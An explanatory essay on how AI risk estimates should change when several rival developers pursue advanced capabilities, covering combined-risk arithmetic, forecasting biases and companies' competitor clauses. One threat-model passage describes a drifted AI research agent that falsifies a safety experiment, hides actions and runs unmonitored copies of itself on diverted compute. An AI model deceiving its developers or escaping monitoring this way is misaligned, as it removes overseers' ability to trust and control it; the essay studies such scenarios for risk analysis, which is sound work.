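# Updating threat models when several rival AI developers are pursuing advanced capabilities

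## Threat models and the developers they must cover

A threat model describes a specific way harm could happen, including who or what causes it, with which capability, by which route, and past which safeguards. AI companies use threat models to decide what to test for before releasing a system, and governments use them to decide what to regulate, buy or prepare against. A company's threat models mostly concern its own systems. But by late 2026 several companies in at least two countries were building systems of similar ability, so anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe had to consider all of them.

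Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The company tests it, adds filters that block requests for help with attacks, and concludes that it is safe enough to release. A week later, the company learns that two competitors are within weeks of the same ability. Its own model and filters haven't changed, but an attacker they block may soon have two other models to try, and software maintainers have less time to fix the flaws. The competitors may also launch sooner. The model's marginal risk (the risk it adds to what is already available) may therefore fall while the total risk rises. The company has to decide which of these changes belong in its risk estimate.

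Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, faced a version of this problem in April 2026, except that it had judged its model too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would get access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. The forecast mattered because withholding a model only delays attackers' access to such tools. The same announcement described checking and patching as the bottleneck, so the number of flaws still open when attackers get a comparable tool depends heavily on how soon another developer builds one.

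### The parts of a threat model

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Slightly generalised, these become five parts that fit any kind of harm: actor, capability, route, safeguards and severity.

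The first threat model is misuse by a ransomware gang, criminals who lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. They need to be able to find a flaw that nobody has repaired and write code to exploit it, which until recently took rare skill. They would get hold of a capable model, use it to scan a widely used program, and then break into the hospitals and firms that run that program. The attack may fail because the model refuses, the company hosting it notices the pattern of requests and closes the account, or the program's maintainers fix the flaw in time. Severity depends on the program. For most Glasswing partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

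Much of that protection disappears if the gang uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No company sees the requests, and retraining can strip out the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly once a developer releases the weights. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* (2026) that open-weight models would take about six months to match the leading ones at finding bugs. He expected that every ransomware group could then turn bugs into weapons without leaving traces for the police.

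A threat model for loss of control must cover different actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This can happen only if a system is able to undermine control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and is in a setting that gives it the chance.

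*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) supplies the details for an example threat model. The actor is an AI agent that does research for a developer and whose goals have drifted from what that developer intended. It can do research with little supervision and hide some of its actions. It falsifies the results of a safety experiment, so that staff trust the next model more than they should, and then uses computing power meant for experiments to run unmonitored copies of itself. The safeguards are staff who thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, tools that detect unexplained use of computing power, and security strong enough to keep the model's software from leaving the company's servers. On severity, the paper's threshold for catastrophic capabilities is the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill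 tens of millions of people. Experts disagree sharply about how likely such outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues report that some find them implausible, while others take human extinction seriously.

Some researchers would not call this second account a threat model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk modeling" instead, because "threat modeling" implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one. The wider use of "threat model" is more convenient when several developers are involved, because the cause can be a criminal, a machine or a careless company.

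*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws a more useful distinction between building a scenario, meaning the causal steps from hazard to harm, and estimating its likelihood and damage. Updating a threat model means revising the scenario, the estimates, or both in response to new evidence. If a test shows that a company's filters fail twice as often as it believed, the steps in the ransomware scenario stay the same but its probability rises. If an equally capable open-weight model appears, the scenario needs a new route that bypasses the company's filters, because adjusting the probability of the old route would not account for it.

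The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to update their threat models in response to threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports. The list does not mention competitors' progress, though a company could include it under threat intelligence or assess competitors' models as well as its own.

### Two ways a rival enters the estimate

A rival is any other developer, company or state-backed, that could reach the same capabilities in the period considered, so a longer period can include more rivals. In April 2026, *New Sages Unrivalled*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that two or three American companies would have Mythos-level ability within about six weeks, with China following later. A company planning for the next two months would therefore have had a couple of rivals to consider, all under the same government, while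 one planning for the next year would have had to include the "many other AI companies" of Anthropic's forecast, some of which might offer no safeguards.

The direct effect of a rival developer is that its own systems may cause harm. A ransomware gang could use any rival's model, and a rogue research agent in one company's data centre is just as dangerous even if a competitor's agents behave well.

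A rival's progress also affects risk indirectly, by changing how other developers behave. Competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They see a similar trade-off between countries, particularly when one government believes that others are not taking comparable precautions. Competitive pressure rarely needs its own threat model, because it usually weakens a safeguard in another threat model. In the loss-of-control example, Clymer and colleagues expect market competition to drive companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, which leaves fewer people able to notice a falsified experiment.

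Some definitions of competitive dynamics conflate a developer's incentive to rush with its decision to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes these dynamics as developers or states racing for advantage and increasing the risk that they release unsafe systems. Racing often does have this effect, but a forecaster who knew only that OpenAI was under pressure would have wrongly predicted how it handled its upcoming model, Astra. On 2 September 2026, the day Anthropic and Google both launched new models, OpenAI said that it had held back parts of Astra for several weeks to build stronger protections, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026).

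The direct and indirect effects of a rival's advance can also be opposite, as they seem to have been after Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, moved ahead and announced Mythos. The direct effect was bad because one more dangerous system existed, and AI Central's *A week of new models* recounts that an unauthorised group reportedly reached it through a contractor's credentials on the day of the announcement. The indirect effect looks better. On 21 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's restricted release as "fear-based marketing". Jordamøn (2026) points out in *The AI Landscape* that ten days later OpenAI adopted the same approach and limited its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to a handpicked group of defenders. Anthropic's example may not have been the reason, since OpenAI might have made the same decision after testing its own model. But anyone who had treated Anthropic's advance only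 as pressure on OpenAI to hurry would have expected a wider release.

A rival with excellent safeguards can increase risk by catching up with the leader, even if its own systems add little danger. In early 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, so that its commitment to delay dangerous work holds only while it believes it has a significant lead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported the change in March. Under a clause like that, a careful competitor that catches up can release the leader from its commitment to delay. A rival that falls behind doesn't clearly reduce risk either. Its systems are weaker, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the players who trailed made more unsafe choices.

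### Who is competing in late 2026

Three American companies were close together at the front. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from all three within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the more restricted Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Elon Musk's xAI was a fourth American contender. Chinese developers were some months behind. They often publish their weights, as DeepSeek did with V4 in April, but not always. Alibaba kept its Qwen4-Max closed in November.

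Public releases don't fully show what developers can build because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. The same may be true in China. Stamos told Axios that Chinese developers could well have very good private models, and that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

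Governments play several roles at once. The US Defense Department is a customer. It cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and within hours OpenAI had announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The US government is also a regulator, and in 2026 it issued an export control directive suspending all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It may become a competitor too. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended that the United States set up a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

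### The single-rival assumption

The usual way to simplify a race with many parties is to assume that only one opponent matters, so that a lead over that opponent, or a limit on what it can do, takes the pressure off everyone. This is the single-rival assumption, and in American debate the rival is generally China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how the story of a two-country race took hold in the United States. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which combines gaining a lead with limiting rivals.

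One of the decent reasons to think this way is the stakes. If the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, as some believe, then losing to a foreign adversary is far worse than losing to a domestic competitor. OpenAI can survive coming second to Google. Someone who sees the contest this way will reasonably expect most of the urgency to disappear once the worst outcome is ruled out. Anthropic made a related argument in its Glasswing announcement, that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep a "decisive lead".

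Another reason is that Washington can order an American company to stop, as the Fable and Mythos directive showed, but has no such power over a Chinese one. If China were far enough behind, a domestic rule might be enough to restrain the remaining competitors.

The companies' own statements also lend the idea some support. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the pace at which models improve, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed him or his proposals. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* identified the question he had left unsettled: whether restraint would survive the claim that an American pause would give a Chinese lab the advantage. If that is the main remaining objection, a secure lead over China would answer it.

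But all this requires the competitive pressure among the American companies to be weak, or easy for Washington to stop. Anthropic's delay clause, as Axios quoted it, refers simply to a significant lead, which OpenAI could end as easily as any company in China. Holding back one developer also does not fix the flaws that another developer's model can find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that blocking a step in one pathway can reduce the risk of that pathway, but claims about overall risk must also consider the alternative routes.

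Rendall and colleagues judge that China, the chosen opponent, does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, the hurry of 2026 came partly from a mistaken belief about China and partly from rivalry among the American companies. In that case, a longer lead over China could at best relieve only the part caused by that belief.

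## Combining the risks from several developers

To estimate how much safer the world becomes when one developer falls behind or has to stop, an analyst needs an estimate of the risk from each developer, a rule for combining those risks, and some view of what the remaining developers will do next.

This example uses three fictional developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Their numbers are invented, and nobody knows a real developer's risk anywhere near this precisely.

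### Updating on news about one rival

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The part in square brackets is the total chance of seeing that evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

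Suppose Alder's analysts think there is a 20% chance that, within three years, Cedar will build a model capable of causing a catastrophe. They then learn that Cedar has signed a contract for a huge computing cluster. They estimate that a company on course to build such a model would sign a contract like this 60% of the time, and any other company 10% of the time. Out of 100 companies in Cedar's position, 20 would be on course, and 12 of those would sign. Of the other 80, 8 would sign. Since 12 of the 20 companies that signed would be on course, the analysts should raise their estimate from 20% to 60%.

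The estimate also depends on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, which is easy to overlook. If Cedar had only announced that it was close to a breakthrough, that might fit the hypothesis just as well, but companies also say this when they aren't close. If 40% of the companies that were not on course would make the same announcement, the estimate should rise only to 27%.

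The analysts still have to estimate the risk from Cedar's progress. If Cedar would have a one in twelve chance of causing a catastrophe with this model, and no chance without it, the contract raises the risk that Cedar causes one from 1.7% to 5%.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Over the same three years, let Alder's risk be 4% and Birch's 3%. Assume for now that the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is then

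1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is one developer's risk. The product is the chance that every developer avoids a catastrophe. Here it is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.885, so the combined risk is 11.5%. Before the news about Cedar's contract it was 8.4%.

Adding the three risks gives 12%, which is slightly too high because it counts the cases with two catastrophes twice. Addition is accurate enough for small risks but not for large ones. Three developers at 40% each would add up to 120%, when the combined risk is 78%. Small risks also accumulate. Ten minor developers at 1% each have a combined risk of 9.6%, more than Alder and Birch together.

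Now suppose that something stops Cedar for good.

| Situation | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 4% | 3% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Cedar stops, the others don't react | 4% | 3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Cedar stops, the others' risks rise by half | 6% | 4.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Cedar stops, the others relax | 3% | 2% | 0% | 4.9% |

Alder and Birch might take more risks because each now has a better chance of winning, or fewer because they feel less threatened. Game theorists can justify either response. If the risk from each rose by about 70%, stopping Cedar would not have reduced the combined risk.

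Reactions that large do happen in other fields. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how dams and levees, which partly protect against floods, encourage people to build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. An estimate that leaves out people's reactions can therefore get even the direction of the change wrong, though this example doesn't show that AI developers would react as householders do.

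### Delaying a rival

Most constraints slow a developer down without stopping it. If Cedar's 5% risk accrues evenly over the three years, a one-year delay leaves two years of risk, or 3.4%. The combined risk is then 10.0%, much closer to the original 11.5% than to the 6.9% that would result from stopping Cedar altogether. Even this overstates the benefit of the delay, because the reduction depends on when the analysts' period ends. If they extend it by a year, Cedar's risk is again the full 5%.

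A delay can still reduce the eventual risk if people use the time well, as Project Glasswing was meant to help software maintainers do. But Alder and Birch could spend the year racing each other. An estimate of the risk from a delayed rival therefore needs to include when the rival will arrive and what will have changed by then.

### Flaws that developers share

The assumption that developers' failures are independent is probably the weakest so far. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways, so if one company misses a defect, the others may well miss it too.

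In an extreme case, the only danger is a hidden defect in a training method that all three developers use. There is a 5% chance that the defect exists and, if it does, each developer has a 90% chance of setting off a catastrophe. The combined risk is 4.995% with all three developers at work and 4.95% without Cedar. Stopping Cedar barely lowers the risk because, if the defect exists, Alder or Birch would very likely trigger the same catastrophe.

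Engineers call this problem common-mode failure. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables controlling the safety systems ran too close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. A shared weakness makes it far more likely that all the backup systems fail at once. The effect is different for AI developers, because one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each developer's own risk stays the same, a shared flaw makes the combined risk lower than the formula suggests, because the developers' failures tend to happen together. It also means that removing one developer reduces the combined risk by less.

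However the risks are connected, the combined risk must lie between the largest single risk, 5%, and the sum of all three, 12%. The independence formula gives a result near the top of that range. If, for example, a shared flaw accounts for 3 percentage points of each developer's risk, which is all of Birch's, and the rest of Alder's and Cedar's risk is independent, the combined risk is 6.0%. Stopping Cedar then reduces it to 4.0%, a drop of two percentage points, compared with nearly five under the independence formula. If nobody reacts to Cedar being stopped, the benefit is exactly the chance that Cedar, and no other developer, would have caused a catastrophe.

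Risks from different developers are especially likely to overlap when they involve misuse. If a ransomware gang could use any of three models to attack the same hospital, removing one leaves the hospital about as exposed as before. Cedar would add much more to the total risk if its model were the only one without safeguards.

### Who gets there first

A different question is which developer will reach some capability first. Only one can be first, so the developers' probabilities add up to 100% if one of them is certain to get there. Suppose the chances are 50% for Alder, 30% for Birch and 20% for Cedar. If Cedar drops out, its 20% is usually divided between the other two in proportion to their existing chances, which raises Alder to 62.5% (50 ÷ 80) and Birch to 37.5% (30 ÷ 80).

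Catastrophe risks don't work this way, because several developers might each cause a catastrophe, or none might. If Cedar stops, Alder's 4% and Birch's 3% rise only if Alder and Birch behave differently. Someone who redistributed Cedar's 5% by the same method would put Alder at 6.9% and Birch at 5.1%, and would conclude that stopping Cedar had made almost no difference.

The two questions do merge if only the winner is dangerous, as some people believe of a race to build AGI. Each developer's risk is then its chance of being first multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it is. Alder's 4% could be 50% × 8%, Birch's 3% could be 30% × 10%, and Cedar's 5% could be 20% × 25%. These add up to exactly 12%, since no two of them can happen together. Without Cedar, the total is 62.5% × 8% plus 37.5% × 10%, or 8.75%. This is well above the independence formula's 6.9%, even though Alder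 and Birch are each no more likely to cause a catastrophe if they win, because one of them now wins the races that Cedar would have won. Someone who thinks the race is winner-takes-all should therefore expect removing one competitor to reduce the risk by less than the independence formula suggests.

Sharing Cedar's chance in proportion is right only when the evidence against Cedar has no bearing on how Alder compares with Birch. If Birch and Cedar were in the same country and the evidence were a new export control, it would count against Birch as well.

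Evidence rarely rules a developer out completely. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes how search-and-rescue planners update their estimates after a team searches one part of a forest and finds nobody. They divide the probability of every other area by 1 − d × p, where p is the chance that the missing person was in the searched area and d is the chance that the team would have found someone who was there. The same rule applies to rival developers. Suppose inspectors would find a leading project at Cedar half the time if one existed, but they find nothing. Cedar's chance of being first falls from 20% to 11%, while Alder's rises to 56% and Birch's to 33%.

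The planners also keep an entry for "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area, and they raise its probability each time a search fails. Hill warns that if this probability starts unrealistically low, it takes far too long to reach a level that anyone acts on. A forecaster who gave all unlisted developers a 2% chance of being first would raise that to only 2.5% after removing Cedar's 20%.

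### What people do when a possibility drops out

People often fail to make this adjustment. In experiments from 1985, Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie gave people short murder mysteries and asked them, after each clue, how likely each suspect was to be guilty. Participants tended to change their estimate only for the suspect the clue concerned. *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes* (Van Wallendael and Hastie, 1990) reports that even when a clue cleared one suspect completely, participants often left their estimates for all the others unchanged. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence as a Model of Human Decision Making* (Mitchell, 1990) adds that the probabilities usually added up to more than 100%, and that some participants raised the probability for suspects they had already put at zero.

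Someone who treated the race this way would leave Alder at 50% and Birch at 30% after Cedar dropped out, and so underrate both. The single-rival assumption is similar, but it also implies that the pressure from the remaining rivals will fall.

Van Wallendael and Hastie ran follow-up experiments with the same kind of mystery. In one, 40 undergraduates chose which clues to see about three or four suspects, and half of them also received an airtight alibi for one suspect. Excluding the alibi, 189 clues led participants to change at least one probability. For 35% of these clues, they changed only the probability for the suspect the clue was about, and for another 13% they moved the probabilities for two or more suspects in the same direction without an offsetting change. So almost half of the revisions wrongly lacked an offsetting change, and most of the others had the wrong proportions. In a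 larger experiment with 120 students and five suspects, 47% of revisions lacked an offsetting change, though this error became less common as clues accumulated.

Some of this may not have been bad reasoning. Mitchell points out that Robinson and Hastie's response scale was marked in steps of five percentage points, and that participants may not have realised that positions between the marks counted. This could explain the revived suspects, none of whom rose above 10%. He also shows that a computer program using Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, behaved much like the participants. The theory lets a person assign belief to a group, as in "one of the other three did it", without dividing it among the members. Someone who reasons this way can clear one suspect without yet having a reason to raise the probability of any particular one of the others.

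Van Wallendael and Hastie had hoped to settle the matter by counting how many clues people asked for. Clearing a suspect should make the case easier, but participants who saw the alibi asked for 2.37 clues about each remaining suspect, against 1.99 for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that people treat each suspect as a separate question, but acknowledged that people might instead have noticed the case was easier and aimed for more certainty. The larger experiment gives some support to the second explanation, since 70% of participants who saw an early alibi named the suspect the clues favoured, compared with 26% of those who solved the case without one.

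People also seem to do better when only two possibilities remain. If so, the failure would be least likely if just Alder and Birch were left in the race, and more likely with six or seven developers.

Even people who keep their probabilities adding up to 100% may redistribute them wrongly after ruling out one possibility. Zhao and Osherson (2014), in *Category-based updating*, showed 41 Princeton students a rapid series of 100 random draws from eight coloured shapes. The students estimated the chance that each shape would be the next draw, learned that it was not one particular shape, and estimated again. The software accepted only answers that added up to 100%. When the excluded shape came from the likelier category, such as blue shapes in a mostly blue series, students tended to give its probability to the other shapes in that category. In 91 of 131 trials, their answers were closer to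 this pattern than to proportional sharing, which divides the probability among all the remaining shapes according to their earlier estimates. When the excluded shape came from the less likely category, proportional sharing fitted better, in 78 of 124 trials.

Forecasters may be tempted to group AI developers by country. Suppose that Birch and Cedar are Chinese, Alder is American, and a forecaster is sure only that China has a 50% chance of being first. If Cedar drops out, the forecaster might give all of its 20% to Birch, which would leave Birch and Alder at 50% each. This would be sensible if the original evidence was about China as a whole, such as its electricity supply, and if Birch could take over what Cedar had been using. It would be a mistake if the forecaster had reached 50% only by adding separate estimates for the two companies.

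Another habit leads to the same answer in this case. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav present evidence that people typically divide a problem into interchangeable possibilities, cross out the ones that new information excludes, and count what is left. Here Alder and Birch are left, so each gets a probability of one half, however strong Alder's position was.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

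A forecaster may have left some developers off the list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the classic experiment on this kind of omission. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The experiment's full tree showed why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Some saw a tree with three of the named branches missing.

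Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have moved their share into "all other problems", but very few moved much of it. The 93 people who saw the full tree gave that category 7.8%. The 29 people whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have given it 46.8%, but they gave it only 14.0%. They gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Another 26 people, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave "other" 22.7% when they should have given it 61.1%.

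Slovic and colleagues add that a second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail. By analogy, a company that lists only its best-known rivals may underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge where it comes from.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake, giving "other" 21.5% when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while laypeople with the same shortened tree moved about 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and the "right" answers came from other participants' estimates, not repair records. The experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list in front of them, but it can't show which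 list gave the most accurate answers.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general theory of this kind of result in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description seems more likely when it spells out the possibilities it contains. The judged probability of A is s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(not A)], where s is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Suppose someone asks whether China or "anyone else" is more likely to build a dangerous system first. If we give the evidence for China a made-up weight of 6 and the evidence for "anyone else" a weight of 4, China gets 60%. If the question names four American companies instead of "anyone else", their evidence might add up to 8. China then gets 43%, although nothing about the world has changed. According to Brenner and Koehler's *Subjective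 Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (1999), people normally judge one candidate among several by weighing it against all the others as a single group.

Doctors show the effect in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total probability of 69%. Longer lists also changed decisions. When medical students read about a different patient, with a fever and a headache, 32% recommended a brain scan after seeing five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% after seeing only sinusitis.

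Hill found a much bigger gap among people whose job includes estimating this kind of residual. He gave 32 trained search planners a map and a story about a missing hunter. Half of them first estimated the chance that the hunter had left the search area, giving 19% on average. They then estimated the chance of each of five possible ways out, and these estimates added up to 72%. When Hill asked again for a single overall figure, they gave 22%.

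The 72% estimate is not necessarily more accurate than the 19% one, because the planners who went through five parts of the search area gave those parts a total of 107%, which is impossible. Redelmeier and colleagues found the same kind of excess when they divided 52 doctors into four groups and asked each group about a different outcome for a heart attack patient. The four average estimates added up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. Going through possibilities one by one can therefore make an estimate too high, just as lumping them together can make it too low. However, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report conditions in which people's probabilities add up to less than 100%.

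When a company estimates the risk from its rivals, how it asks the question can matter as much as the evidence. A single question about "other developers" will probably produce an estimate that is too low. Asking separately about ten named developers may produce estimates that are too high, and the formula for combined risk would compound the error. Asking both ways and investigating the difference is more useful than trusting either answer.

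### From the laboratory to expert teams

Some of these mistakes should be rare in a professional team, which can keep its first-arrival forecasts in a spreadsheet that always adds up to 100%. Zhao and Osherson's pilot tests suggested that Princeton undergraduates already know that such probabilities should add up to 100%. But expertise in judging evidence isn't enough by itself to prevent these mistakes. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that 91.9% of a group of intelligence analysts gave probabilities that did not add up correctly. About two thirds of the group gave totals above 100%, and about a quarter gave totals below it.

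The evidence on training is mixed. Robinson and Hastie taught some participants the basics of probability, but Mitchell reports that these people either carried on as before or gave answers that showed no build-up of evidence. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* is more encouraging, as its title suggests. This may be because the analysts learned a way to lay out the information, while Robinson and Hastie's participants had to apply the principles they learned in their heads.

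The missing-branch problem is more likely to persist in an expert team, because a spreadsheet can't include a possibility that nobody thought of. Averaging several colleagues' views won't help much if they all start from the same list. Experience may not help either. Among Hill's planners, 8 of the 16 most experienced raised their overall estimate after considering its parts, compared with 3 of the 16 least experienced. That difference was not statistically significant, and there was no correct answer to show whether the changes were improvements. Hill suggests that planners consider how the person could have left the search area before they divide up the area itself. A company could likewise begin with the developers it had left out. But Hill also warns that this approach could make planners abandon the right area too soon, and he recommends more research before anyone adopts it.

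One reason for caution about applying these experiments to AI is that almost all of them concern possibilities that exclude one another, such as which suspect committed a murder or which disease a patient has. They fit the question of which developer will be first, but they fit less well the question of who might cause a catastrophe, because several developers could.

Murder suspects also don't change their behaviour when a detective clears one of them. Leaving the other suspects' probabilities unchanged is a mistake in a mystery, but leaving Alder at 4% and Birch at 3% in a catastrophe estimate is a prediction that both developers will carry on as before. None of these experiments tested how well people make such predictions.

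## How developers revise their estimates when rivals move

When a rival releases a powerful model, a developer has to decide whether to revise its estimate of the danger and whether to change its own safeguards. Several companies have published rules for the second decision. Under most of these rules, the company compares its model with whatever else is available, so the decision depends heavily on what exactly it includes in that comparison.

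### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total probability of a harm, whoever contributes to it, while marginal risk is always relative to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues list several possible baselines. A company can compare its model with human performance, its own previous model, a competitor's model, or the world at an earlier date, such as the models available in 2023.

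Returning to the fictional developers Alder and Cedar, suppose criminals have a 2% chance of carrying out a major attack next year if they have no capable model, 10% if they can use either company's model alone without safeguards, and 10.5% if they can use both. Alder would then add half a percentage point to the risk by releasing its model without safeguards if Cedar had already done so, but 8 points if Cedar had not.

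If Cedar's managers do the same calculation with Alder's model as the baseline, they also get half a point. But the two models together raise the risk by 8.5 points, so 7.5 of those points appear in neither company's estimate. Both calculations are correct. Marginal risk measures what would change if one company acted differently and the others carried on as before, and very little would change when attackers can easily swap one model for another.

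Companies still have good reasons to compare a model's risk with that of rival models. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are too rare to measure their absolute probability well, but a comparison between two models can be meaningful even if both probabilities are uncertain. Other industries use similar comparisons, though often to stop standards from falling. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they offer is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

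### What the companies' rules allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the versions then in force referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and version | How a rival's model can matter | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival's model has a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgement, safeguards that stay stronger than the rival's, and shared information to prove it |
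| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | If a rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic may lower its own | Acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the harm would not occur without that particular model | None |
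| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what its model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what its model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models | None |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses apply after the company has concluded that a capability calls for safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their model with existing ones earlier, when they decide whether it is dangerous. This earlier comparison makes a rival's effect harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI has promised to announce if it relaxes a safeguard, but a company whose model falls below the threshold because a similar one already exists has no such change to announce.

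Meta's definition is the most permissive if we read it literally. Once Alder and Cedar both have a model that could enable an attack, an attacker without access to one could use the other, so neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

These clauses became common quite quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It adopted the broader clause in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision, but both companies added one in 2025. Google DeepMind then removed a line suggesting that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company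 still argued that some measures benefit society much less if only part of the industry uses them.

### The case for lowering safeguards

Suppose two developers, Alder and Cedar, have equally capable models, and anyone can download Cedar's. If Alder's filters block a request for help with an attack, the attacker can switch to Cedar's model the same day, so the filters Alder paid for barely reduce the risk.

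The filters also have drawbacks for other people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) discusses AI that could help develop new biological weapons. Blocking every use of a model that might contribute to this could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences, and Anthropic was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would justify the burden on society. If a rival model without such filters is available, the filters prevent less harm but hinder researchers just as much.

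A company that keeps expensive safeguards may also lose customers to a rival that has none. Those customers then use a less protected model, and the careful company has less money for safety research and less influence over policy. It might do more good by spending what the safeguards cost on fixing software flaws or detecting attacks.

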